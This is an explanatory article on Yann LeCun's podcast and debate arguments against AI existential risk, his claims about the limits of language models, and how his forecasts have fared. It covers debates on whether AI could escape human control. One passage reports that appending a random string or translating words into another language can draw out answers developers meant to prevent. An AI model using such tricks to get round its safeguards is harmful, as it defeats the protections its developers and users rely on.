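# Yann LeCun's podcast arguments against AI existential risk, and how far they spoke for Meta

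## Who was Yann LeCun at Meta, and what did he say on which podcasts?

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. He worked at Meta (called Facebook until 2021) from 2013 until the end of 2025, where he founded the fundamental research lab, FAIR, and later became chief AI scientist. During those years he became the best-known senior researcher to reject the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He argued this on social media, in public debates and, at greatest length, on podcasts.

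LeCun comes from the suburbs of Paris. In his doctoral work, completed in 1987, he proposed an early form of backpropagation, a method of tracing a network's errors back to the connections that caused them and correcting those connections. He then spent a year in Toronto as a postdoc under Geoffrey Hinton and in 1988 joined Bell Labs, where he developed convolutional neural networks. These detect the same small patterns at every position in an image, which makes them good at reading handwriting. He helped build a cheque-reading system that NCR and other companies deployed. He has been a professor at New York University since 2003 and kept that post while at Meta.

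LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). People in the field often call them the godfathers of AI, but they disagree about existential risk. In the spring of 2023 Hinton began to warn publicly about the technology he had helped to create, and Bengio took the same side. LeCun described the disagreement that June in an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub. He said Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 to 100 years away and now thought it might be 20. His own objection was to the idea that an intelligent system would necessarily come to dominate. He did not think this was true even among humans, whose leaders are not generally the smartest people.

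### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. That piece is a token, a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (likelier tokens get picked more often), adds it to the end of the text and starts again with the longer text. Computer scientists call this loop autoregressive, because each output depends on the ones before it. In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a whole passage $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is a product of single steps:

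$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Much of LeCun's case depends on the claim that a machine working this way cannot plan what it is going to say.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most tasks. LeCun dislikes the term because he regards human intelligence as specialised. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), which later became the name of his company. A model has open weights when its maker publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. LeCun usually calls this "open source". He and some of his interviewers use "doomer" for a person who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

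### The appearances

The fullest record of LeCun's podcast arguments is in three conversations with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts a long-form interview show. The first, *Yann LeCun* (episode 36), dates from August 2019, when the Lex Fridman Podcast was still called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. The second, also titled *Yann LeCun* (episode 258), followed in January 2022. The third, episode 416, is from March 2024. The podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* covers all two and three-quarter hours of it, and the part on "AI doomers" begins a little after the two-hour mark.

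The Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, took place between the second and the third. The organisers also released it as a podcast. In *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Munk Debates then released the interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had recorded with each speaker beforehand. LeCun's conversation with The Hub is one of these. In January 2025 he appeared with Dava Newman, the head of the MIT Media Lab, at a town hall in Davos, which dig.watch's *Debating Technology* summarises. In December 2025 he was a guest on the podcast The Information Bottleneck.

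| Date | Appearance | How he was billed | Main claim about risk, or other point of note |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 36 | Vice president and chief AI scientist, Facebook | Too early to ask how to design objectives for autonomous machines |
| January 2022 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 258 | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Machines will surpass humans in every domain, but only after a long time |
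| June 2023 | Interview in The Hub | One of four "professors and scientists" | Safety is an engineering problem, like making turbojets reliable |
| 22 June 2023 | Munk Debate, Toronto | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta | AI is no existential threat, because people will keep it under control |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 416 | Chief AI scientist, Meta | The doom scenarios rest on mostly false assumptions; concentrated control of AI is the bigger danger |
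| January 2025 | Davos town hall | Leader of AI research at Meta | LLMs have serious limits |
| December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck | Chief AI scientist, Meta | He still had the Meta title a month after confirming that he would leave |

LeCun had given up the day-to-day management of FAIR years before the Davos summary described him as leading AI research at Meta. In an on-stage interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, covered in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that nobody reported to him: "I don't run any organization."

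### The Munk Debate

The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a public call to pause AI development. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, an AI and cognitive science researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. Munk Debates listed both LeCun's New York professorship and his Meta title in *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*.

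Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements (von Wendt, 2023). Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* is also the most useful short account of who argued what. He calls himself "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark, so his summaries of the other side deserve some caution. He also made a mistake in summarising his own side. He listed 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's probability of catastrophe, but Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI, taken from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers.

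LeCun and Mitchell held different positions. According to von Wendt, Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, so the question of danger hardly arose. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, though important parts were still missing, but denied that it would be dangerous. He argued that nobody would build an unsafe system and that people with good intentions would have better AI than people with bad ones. He considered catastrophe about as likely as an asteroid wiping out humanity, a chance Tegmark then put at one in 100 million. LeCun's view is more vulnerable because it depends on people succeeding in controlling machines cleverer than themselves, while slow progress alone would make Mitchell right, at least for a while.

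Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion that AI poses an existential threat, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the closing votes by email. A first result showed 61 per cent for and 39 against; the final tally was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains support wins, though most voters still backed the motion.

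The vote is decent evidence that LeCun's case did not collapse in front of a lay audience, but very weak evidence that it persuaded anybody. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email, and those who did may not have been representative of the full hall. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, which does not follow from a net swing of three points. As many as 20 per cent could have switched, if most of those changes cancelled each other out.

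### From 2019 to 2024

In his first interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun discussed AI risk in connection with the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He readily agreed that a machine pursuing an objective without the right constraints will do damaging things, and that people would "eventually" have to work out how to prevent this. He suggested hardwiring some limits, a sort of Hippocratic oath for machines, though he rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as impractical. But he did not think the question worth much effort yet. He said existing systems were specialised and did not really pursue objectives, and that until somebody had an idea of how to design an autonomous intelligent machine, asking how to design its objectives was "a little too abstract".

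By January 2022, LeCun was speaking more about where the research would end up. Asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether machines could match human intelligence in all the domains where humans have it, he answered with "an unqualified yes" and said they would at some point exceed it in all of them. He added that "this is not for tomorrow", whatever Elon Musk and others believed, and claimed that people at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had also come round to longer timescales. He said little about catastrophe. The worry he mentioned was that humans would come down a few notches from their pedestal, which is more a matter of pride than survival, and he expected the machines to amplify human intelligence. He also predicted that autonomous machines would have emotions, such as fear when they foresaw a bad outcome, and perhaps attachments to people.

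The public argument changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and, the following spring, Hinton issued his warnings and Tegmark called for a pause. When Fridman interviewed LeCun again on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he asked him to explain the doomers' perspective and why it was wrong. LeCun answered that superintelligence would not arrive as a single event, so there would be time to learn. He said many groups would build intelligent systems, and the well-behaved systems could police any that went rogue. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to some social species and which engineers have no reason to copy. Designers could build in guardrails, he said, and improve them by trial and correction as engineers did with jet engines. He expected human-level systems to take "at least a decade and probably much more", and saw a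 much bigger danger in a few companies controlling everybody's information through proprietary AI.

So he went from putting the question off to answering it in detail, though by his own account advances in the machines hardly justified the change. In 2019 his reason for waiting was that nobody knew how to build an autonomous intelligent system. In 2024 he still thought nobody had built one, and he agreed with his critics that LLMs, the systems that did exist, "are not controllable". He was confident about a different kind of system, one that would choose its outputs by optimising set objectives. His interview with The Hub shows the step in between. He said he had given AI safety a lot of thought and had come to "a potential solution", but he and his colleagues did not know whether it worked because they had not built it. A few sentences later he concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

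Five years of work on the design gave LeCun better grounds for firmer opinions about how it should work than for the claim his opponents contested, that it would be safe. His evidence for its safety in 2024 was roughly what it had been in 2019. His proposed safeguards had not changed much either. Two of the guardrails he offered Fridman in 2024 were to obey humans, and not to obey them where this would hurt other humans. When Fridman remarked that he had heard that before somewhere, LeCun agreed, "Maybe in a book," presumably meaning one of Asimov's.

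LeCun did not argue in any of the three conversations that machines could not become more intelligent than people. Summaries that group him with those who think advanced AI is impossible misstate his position.

### Podcasts as evidence

Long interviews help show how someone reasons because the host can ask follow-up questions. In 2024 Fridman asked whether guardrails might have unintended consequences, and LeCun conceded that designing them was "not a simple problem" and that there would be no mathematical proof of safety. A prepared statement might have left that out. But hosts also influence how a guest's views come across. Fridman opened the episode by summing up LeCun's view of AGI ("It will not escape human control") in terms more absolute than some of what followed, and closed it by thanking him for speaking his mind. Clips are less reliable than the hosts' summaries. The same episode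 starts with a clip of LeCun saying that keeping AI under lock and key "would lead to a very bad future", but in the full answer, more than two hours later, he says it would lead "to potentially a very bad future".

Transcripts also introduce errors, so a point that depends on a single word can be verified only against the audio. The transcript of the 2024 episode comes with a warning about errors, and it gives the data reaching a small child's visual cortex as "10 to 15 bytes" where LeCun meant 10<sup>15</sup>, a quadrillion. It also has him describing the fear that intelligent species end up "distinguishing" others, almost certainly a mishearing of "extinguishing". The machine-made transcript of the 2022 interview does not label the speakers, so readers must infer from context which of the two men imagined a household robot with "its own kind of volition" that decides to leave its owner.

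A recording can show what LeCun said, when he said it and what title he held, but not whether Meta agreed or whether his job shaped his opinion. Von Wendt raised the second doubt after watching him in Toronto. Fridman was more careful about this in his 2024 introduction than he may sound. He said "he and Meta AI" when describing the open release of models, but named only LeCun when describing the criticism of people who warn of an existential threat.

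## Why did he argue that language models could not become dangerously intelligent?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman asked LeCun why LLMs would not go all the way to superhuman intelligence. LeCun began with four abilities that he thinks any intelligent creature needs: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. He said LLMs had none of these, or had them only "in a very primitive way". He gave the same list at Davos in January 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, and again in Geneva that July. He did not think LLMs were useless. When Nicholas Thompson asked him in Geneva whether he still considered them a dead end, he called this "a bit of a fake news" and said he had meant a dead end for anyone trying to reach human-level AI, according to dig.watch.

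### The four missing abilities

For LeCun, understanding the physical world means having a world model, an internal model that predicts how a possible action would change the current state. People use one when they picture a water bottle after a quarter turn, which he points out they can do without words. He thinks an LLM, which learns from text, cannot get a good world model.

An LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and it produces every token by applying the same function to the text so far. Anything it retains about a conversation therefore has to be in that text. Developers can save notes and feed them back in later, which works for many purposes, but the network itself doesn't learn from them.

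LeCun's usual example of planning is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means hailing a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up, and so on down to the control of single muscles. Nobody could plan the whole trip in that much detail beforehand, so people plan roughly and fill in the details as they go. Fridman suggested asking an LLM for ten steps, then for ten smaller steps within each. LeCun agreed that an LLM could do this down to the smallest steps that words can describe, if its training had included similar plans, and he added that most people learn their plans from others too. He still denied that it could plan for situations unlike any in its training, or work out how to get up from a chair. This is a much narrower claim than his earlier one that LLMs "certainly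 can't plan". A plan for doing harm through a computer might need only steps that words can describe.

He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers can play chess and solve integrals, but struggle to pick up an object. LeCun's version was that LLMs could pass the bar exam, yet no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the dinner table like a ten-year-old. This is a good warning against inferring general intelligence from an exam result. It is weaker as reassurance, because a machine that cannot clear a table may still be very good at more important tasks.

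LeCun's argument rested on his view of how LLMs work. He said that people usually think in some abstract form before putting the thought into French or English, whereas an LLM "instinctively" produces one word after another, like a distracted person answering an easy question. Fridman objected that producing one token at a time might be enough if the model choosing them were sufficiently good. LeCun replied that this assumed the LLM had an internal world model, which was the point in dispute.

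Mathematics partly supports Fridman's objection. The product formula for autoregressive models can factorise any probability distribution over texts into next-token probabilities, including the distribution of essays by someone who plans every paragraph. To predict such essays well, a network might have to anticipate what comes later in them. So the fact that a network produces words one at a time does not show whether it plans ahead. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, made a related argument when he debated LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produces great complexity, and cited studies suggesting that LLMs develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

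### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's argument that text cannot teach a machine about the world comes with some arithmetic. An LLM in 2024 trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, at about two bytes each. He said a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the capacity of the optic nerve at roughly 20 megabytes a second. That gives

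$$\text{text: } 10^{13}\times 2 = 2\times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

$$\text{vision: } 16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times (2\times 10^{7}) \approx 1.15\times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

so the child has taken in some 58 times as much data as the LLM. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that language adds comparatively little.

The multiplication is right, but the figure of 20 megabytes a second is doubtful. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* compared it with an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. That change alone would cut the ratio from 58 to about six.

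LeCun's figures later moved the same way. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* gives the rate as 2 megabytes a second and the child's total as about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The text had grown to 30 trillion tokens, also about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, so the ratio is now roughly one. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him in 2026: "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs." The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, on the same talk, gives 10<sup>14</sup> bytes for all the text on the internet. The Decoder's account of the 2025 debate combines the old rate of 20 megabytes a second with the new total of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which is inconsistent because a child would reach that total in about four months at that rate.

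LeCun has argued both that a young child takes in more data than an LLM is trained on and that the two amounts are about equal. These claims support different conclusions, but he has used them to support nearly the same one. In 2024, he said that all the text used for training was "really not that much data". If the totals are equal, the amount of text can't be what holds LLMs back, and the argument has to be that text is the wrong kind of data. The later version, with equal totals, does show that video is plentiful. TeamDay puts 10<sup>14</sup> bytes at about half an hour of uploads to YouTube.

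Fridman had questioned whether bytes were the right measure. He said language is already compressed, so a megabyte of it may hold far more knowledge than a megabyte of vision. LeCun did not answer this directly at first, but half an hour later he told Fridman, "You're right about that," and replied that compressed data is harder to learn from. A network that learns by predicting missing pieces depends on redundancy, where one part of the data gives clues about another, and vision has much more redundancy than text.

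That may well be true, but it changes the argument. If vision is so redundant, then most of those 10<sup>15</sup> bytes give the child no new information, and the *Highlights* post suggests that the real information content is orders of magnitude lower. LeCun's own preferred design discards most visual detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Text can be compressed further too, so a fair comparison would have to adjust both figures. People born blind also pose a problem for the argument, because they learn about gravity and solid objects without visual data. LeCun could point to touch, which he told Fridman has a similar bandwidth, but the example suggests that the volume of visual data is not what matters.

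Fridman also suggested that common sense might be hidden in text "between the lines". If Fridman knocked a cup over, people would joke about it, and from enough such jokes a reader could work out that cups fall and break. LeCun answered that people don't bother to say what everyone already knows, and that most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text". Neither man offered a measurement, but tests of physical reasoning can provide evidence, and LeCun has a track record of dated predictions about them.

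LeCun did not think that adding images to an LLM would be enough. Developers already did this by converting images into something like tokens, and in 2024 he called the results "basically hacks". A network can give a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but it cannot do this for every possible next frame of a video because there are too many. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus*, he says that cutting video into token-like squares and predicting those "doesn't work that well" either. This is a serious argument about how to build a robot, but it is less relevant to what a system could accomplish through text and code.

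### Do errors pile up?

Fridman also asked about hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make in fluent prose. LeCun replied with what is probably his best-known argument against these systems. Each token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is the same at every step, and the errors are independent, then an answer of *n* tokens stays right with probability

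$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n\approx \exp(-en)$$

The decline is very steep, even for small error rates:

| Answer length | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.01, with 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.00005 | practically 0 | 0.37 |

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the conclusion on his slide: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." He was more careful with Fridman, calling independence "a very strong assumption", but he immediately added that the drift "is exponential", as though the assumption held.

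The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) agrees in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Miranda objects to the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. The last column of the table drops only the third assumption. If the LLM, or a program checking its work, repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and an answer of 1,000 tokens goes from almost certainly wrong to about 90 per cent likely to be right. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but the answer can be about a hundred times longer before that chance drops to the same level.

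Continuing repair can change the shape too. Suppose that at every step a text that has gone wrong has some chance *r* of getting back on track. The probability *p* of being on track then follows

$$p_{t+1}=(1-e)\,p_t+r\,(1-p_t)$$

and settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1 this is about 0.91, however long the text gets. Miranda puts forward a model of this type as a rival to LeCun's, to be fitted to real systems with checkers, and does not claim that it has already won.

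In posts on Twitter, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun defined *e* as the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". One could defend his formula by reading this as covering only errors that the LLM never corrects. But nobody has measured *e* in that sense, it might be tiny, and it would shrink as LLMs got better at catching their own mistakes. The formula would then no longer predict failure at any particular length.

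The best argument for LeCun's side rests more on what happens after a mistake than on the formula. The 2023 forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a version of it from a commenter, Razied. An LLM learns to continue text that humans wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, which is always slightly different. If it is commenting on a chess game and writes that the queen is gone when she is still on the board, it will treat the mistake as fact, and its next moves will make even less sense. Razied thought developers would need an enormous collection of LLM mistakes with corrections to fix this, which was "unlikely to ever exist".

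The bluntest reply in that discussion was that "inner monologue works", a point that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the writer Gwern. An LLM that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice, and replace it with a right one, so the chance of error does not always rise with length. A defender of LeCun's conclusion argued instead that if an LLM's habits differ at all from those of human writers, then with every token the probability that a human would have produced exactly its text falls further below the probability that the LLM would. That is true, but much the same would hold for two good writers with different styles, and it does not make either of them incoherent.

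The missing collection of mistakes that Razied described also turned out to be less of an obstacle than it looked, because developers do not have to write it by hand. They can let an LLM attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed, so the argument was strongest against systems that only imitate. LeCun described this process himself in the *Dædalus* interview, and noted that a computer can check the attempts when they are programs or mathematical proofs.

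Later experiments count against the formula but give LeCun's worry some support. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that LLMs become more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. The errors were therefore not independent, and the dependence made matters worse, much as in the chess example. Making the LLMs larger did not remove this effect. Having them think before answering reduced it and let them carry out much longer tasks in one go.

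Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts through three LLMs on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists. They report that a curve of the form (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> "does not fit the empirical data well". Their explanation is that small inaccuracies in the network build up together until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. For one choice of its parameters, the formula they derive from this reduces to

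$$a = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{r c^{2}}\right)$$

where *a* is accuracy, *c* the length of the task and *r* a noise rate. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 0.98 at length 50 and 0.63 at length 100. An exponential curve through the second point would already have dropped to 0.80 at length 50. So LLMs stay reliable for longer than LeCun's formula predicts, then fall off quickly, and at great lengths decline more slowly than it predicts. Accuracy still goes towards zero in the end. The fit was not perfect, and on one task it failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli also note that an LLM could solve such problems easily by writing a program.

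Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption that every token has the same chance of error. In the studies they cite, only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest are mostly grammar and stock phrases. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are critical, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and the others are safe, the probability that the answer stays right is 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 0.40. It would be about 0.00004 if all 1,000 tokens carried that risk. To avoid exponential decline altogether, they have to assume that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

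Training may be a more lasting problem. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes snowballing errors from a failure caused by "teacher forcing", the practice of giving a network the correct beginning of an answer at every step of training. On a path-finding problem, a network trained this way can fail to learn the plan at all, and then it goes wrong without small errors building up. Backtracking might fix the snowballing, but no software wrapped around the trained network can supply a plan it never learned. This would have been a better argument for LeCun's conclusion than the formula, but it applies to only one training method, which developers can change.

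Fridman asked whether truth exerts a "gravitational pull". LeCun replied that people ask many similar questions, so fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80 per cent of them, but the remaining "long tail" is too large to cover. Someone can add a random string of characters to a prompt, or translate a few words into another language, and get nonsense or an answer the developers meant to prevent. This reply did not rely on the formula either. When Fridman asked what share of ordinary prompts would break an LLM in this way, LeCun gave no figure.

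### Thinking for longer

LeCun told Fridman that LLMs' reasoning must be primitive because they use the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. A typical network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, plus a little more as the text gets longer. In Geneva he gave the example of a yes-or-no question. A person would think about a hard one for a long time, but an LLM that answers immediately can use only one token's worth of computation after reading the question.

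This is correct for an LLM that answers immediately. But LeCun also said that the total is "proportional to number of token produced", so an LLM can get round the limit by writing out its working first. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working, it has 10,000 times as much computation for its yes or no. The extra steps are useful because the LLM can read its intermediate results and build on them. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that this written working, or chain of thought, increases what such a network can compute. With unlimited working and unlimited numerical precision, some version of the network solves their tasks perfectly.

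By the time of the Geneva interview in July 2025, models that reasoned in this way were in general use. LeCun answered there that people do most of their thinking in their heads, without writing it down, "unless you do mathematics", or perhaps coding. These are large exceptions, because a machine could become very capable in mathematics and code without handling physical objects, and code is a major concern for people who worry about AI.

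In the *Dædalus* interview he defined LLMs differently. He said that LLMs that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". One can define the term that way, but doing so does not obviously exclude a model that writes one long chain of reasoning, token by token. It also makes the claim that LLMs cannot reason much harder to refute, since a system that reasons well will no longer count as an LLM. The distinction hardly matters for assessing risk, because a system could be dangerous whether or not it is a pure LLM.

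LeCun acknowledged that generating candidate answers and selecting among them was a kind of search, but he called it "incredibly wasteful" because choosing among a thousand answers means running the LLM a thousand times. Text comes in separate units, so a program can't change a word slightly and see whether the answer improves. In a continuous space of abstract representations, it could compute which small change would improve the answer most and keep going in that direction. He wants future systems to search in that space first and then turn the result into words.

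LeCun is surely right that blind search takes a lot of computing. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a model needs about 500 attempts for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, and something still has to recognise the good one. But this is still search, and it gets cheaper as the price of computing falls. A developer may be willing to pay for it to get a proof or a working program.

LeCun's approach has difficulties too. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares LLMs with models that score whole texts at once. Turning those scores into probabilities requires adding them up over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of only 20 tokens. LLMs avoid this sum by working token by token, which is a large part of why they are practical. LeCun proposes to do without probabilities, but he then needs another way to ensure that the system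 gives bad scores to all the wrong answers that were not in its training data. His alternative design includes methods for this.

### Limited is not the same as harmless

Nearly all of this suggests that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. That does not prove that they are safe, and in the 2024 interview LeCun spent far more time on the first claim than on the second. When Fridman turned to existential risk, more than an hour after the discussion of errors, LeCun relied mainly on other arguments, that AI would progress gradually and would have no drive to dominate.

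LeCun has sometimes linked the limits of LLMs to his view that AI is not an existential risk. In the 2025 debate with Brown, The Decoder reports, he argued that danger arises only when systems become autonomous, and that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot really plan. In Geneva, Thompson suggested that LeCun's optimism came partly from his belief that LLMs would never become all-powerful. LeCun agreed, but went on to describe a different kind of optimism, his confidence that human-level AI would arrive.

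Whether these limits make LLMs safe depends on how much planning a catastrophe would take, and LeCun conceded to Fridman that LLMs could plan in words in situations their training had prepared them for. His account of intelligence also raises a problem for using human-level intelligence as the threshold for danger. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills, and that one cannot rank two very different kinds of mind on a single scale. If so, a machine could be worse than a cat at understanding the physical world but better than any human at breaking into computers, and its average level, if that meant anything, would not show how much harm it could do.

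He did argue directly that LLMs were harmless in one specific area, biological and chemical weapons. He told Fridman that a growing number of studies seemed to show that an LLM "doesn't help" someone build such a weapon if they already have a search engine and a library. He added that written instructions are a small part of the job, since even experienced engineers blow up a dozen rocket engines before one works. His point about instructions is a good one and does not depend on how capable the LLM is. His claim about the studies applied to the models of early 2024, and a more capable model would need new tests.

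Elsewhere he has treated the limits of LLMs as a source of danger. He accepts his critics' point that nobody can fully control them, and his long-tail argument implies that no amount of fine-tuning will make them behave properly on every prompt. *The Agentic Surge a Castle Built on Sand* (Toback, 2026) reports that he called the push to use LLMs as the basis for agents, which act on a user's behalf, a "recipe for disaster". According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*, he considers LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and faults them for being unable to predict the consequences of their actions. This does not directly contradict his views on existential risk, because such a system might destroy a company's files without threatening humanity. But he cannot treat the same inability as both reassuring and alarming without saying how much power people will give these systems.

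Even proof that LLMs could never match humans would not rule out danger from other machines. LeCun expects other machines to surpass people in all domains, and said in Geneva that this might happen within a decade.

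## How have his forecasts about language models held up?

LLMs now do several things that LeCun said they could not do, especially in mathematics and programming. His doubts about machines in the physical world have held up better, and the dates he gave for human-level AI are still years away. Some of his statements described only the LLMs of the time. But when Lex Fridman asked on his podcast in March 2024 whether their weak reasoning was a fundamental flaw, LeCun said yes before Fridman had finished the question, so it is fair to compare his claims with what later models did.

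| Date | Forecast | What would refute it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | A correct answer from such a model | Wrong |
| March 2024 | LLMs "can't really reason", and the flaw is fundamental | An LLM solving problems that nobody had solved | Wrong in mathematics |
| March 2024 | LLMs can't plan for situations they have never met | An LLM finishing long, unfamiliar tasks | Wrong for many computer tasks, open for physical ones |
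| March 2024 | Systems that reason will look very different from autoregressive LLMs | Good reasoning from systems that still produce one token after another | Wrong so far |
| March 2024 | Adding images will not give LLMs a cat's understanding of the world | No agreed test | Undecided |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take at least a decade | Human-level AI before March 2034 | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | Just scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI | Human-level AI from scale alone | Not refuted, hard to test |
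| December 2025 | LLMs with more synthetic data and more reinforcement learning will never lead to superintelligence | Superintelligence by that route | Not refuted, no deadline |

### The object on the table

LeCun made his most specific forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, he said, but he believed that "no text in the world" explained this. A machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", was therefore "never going to learn about this". OpenAI's newest GPT model at the time was GPT-3.

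Anyone can check this forecast, and it failed quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled LeCun's prediction in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and remarked that GPT-4 reasoned about physical interactions with ease. Later models have an unfair advantage on this exact question, because transcripts of the interview are online and contain the answer. This is much less of a problem for GPT-4, because OpenAI gave September 2021, before the interview, as the cut-off for most of its training data.

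A defender of LeCun could reply that GPT-4 also accepts images, so it was not purely a text model. That is a reasonable point about GPT-4, but it does not save his premise that the information is missing from text. Physics textbooks discuss blocks on moving surfaces at length. Friction carries the block along as long as

$$a \le \mu g$$

where *a* is the acceleration of the surface, *μ* the coefficient of static friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With *μ* = 0.4 the object stays put up to about 3.9 metres per second squared. Jerk the table harder than that and the object slides, which is how people pull a tablecloth out from under the plates. The textbooks therefore cover an exception that LeCun's "completely obvious" answer left out, and a model that has learned the rule doesn't need a separate sentence about every table.

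None of this shows that a model can pick up the object. He could still be right in his broader claim that text alone gives too little knowledge of the physical world for human-level intelligence.

### Reasoning and planning

In March 2024 LeCun said that LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", though he allowed that they might do such things in a primitive way. This was a harsh but defensible description of the models available then. He also made the stronger claim that LLMs could not plan for situations they had never encountered and would have to "regurgitate the template" from their training.

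He also told Fridman that an LLM produces "one token after the other without planning the answer". Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different rhyme. Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning, though on a very small scale, and the model did it while still producing the line one token at a time.

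Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concern much longer work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the human working time at which it succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the curve they fit is

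$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$
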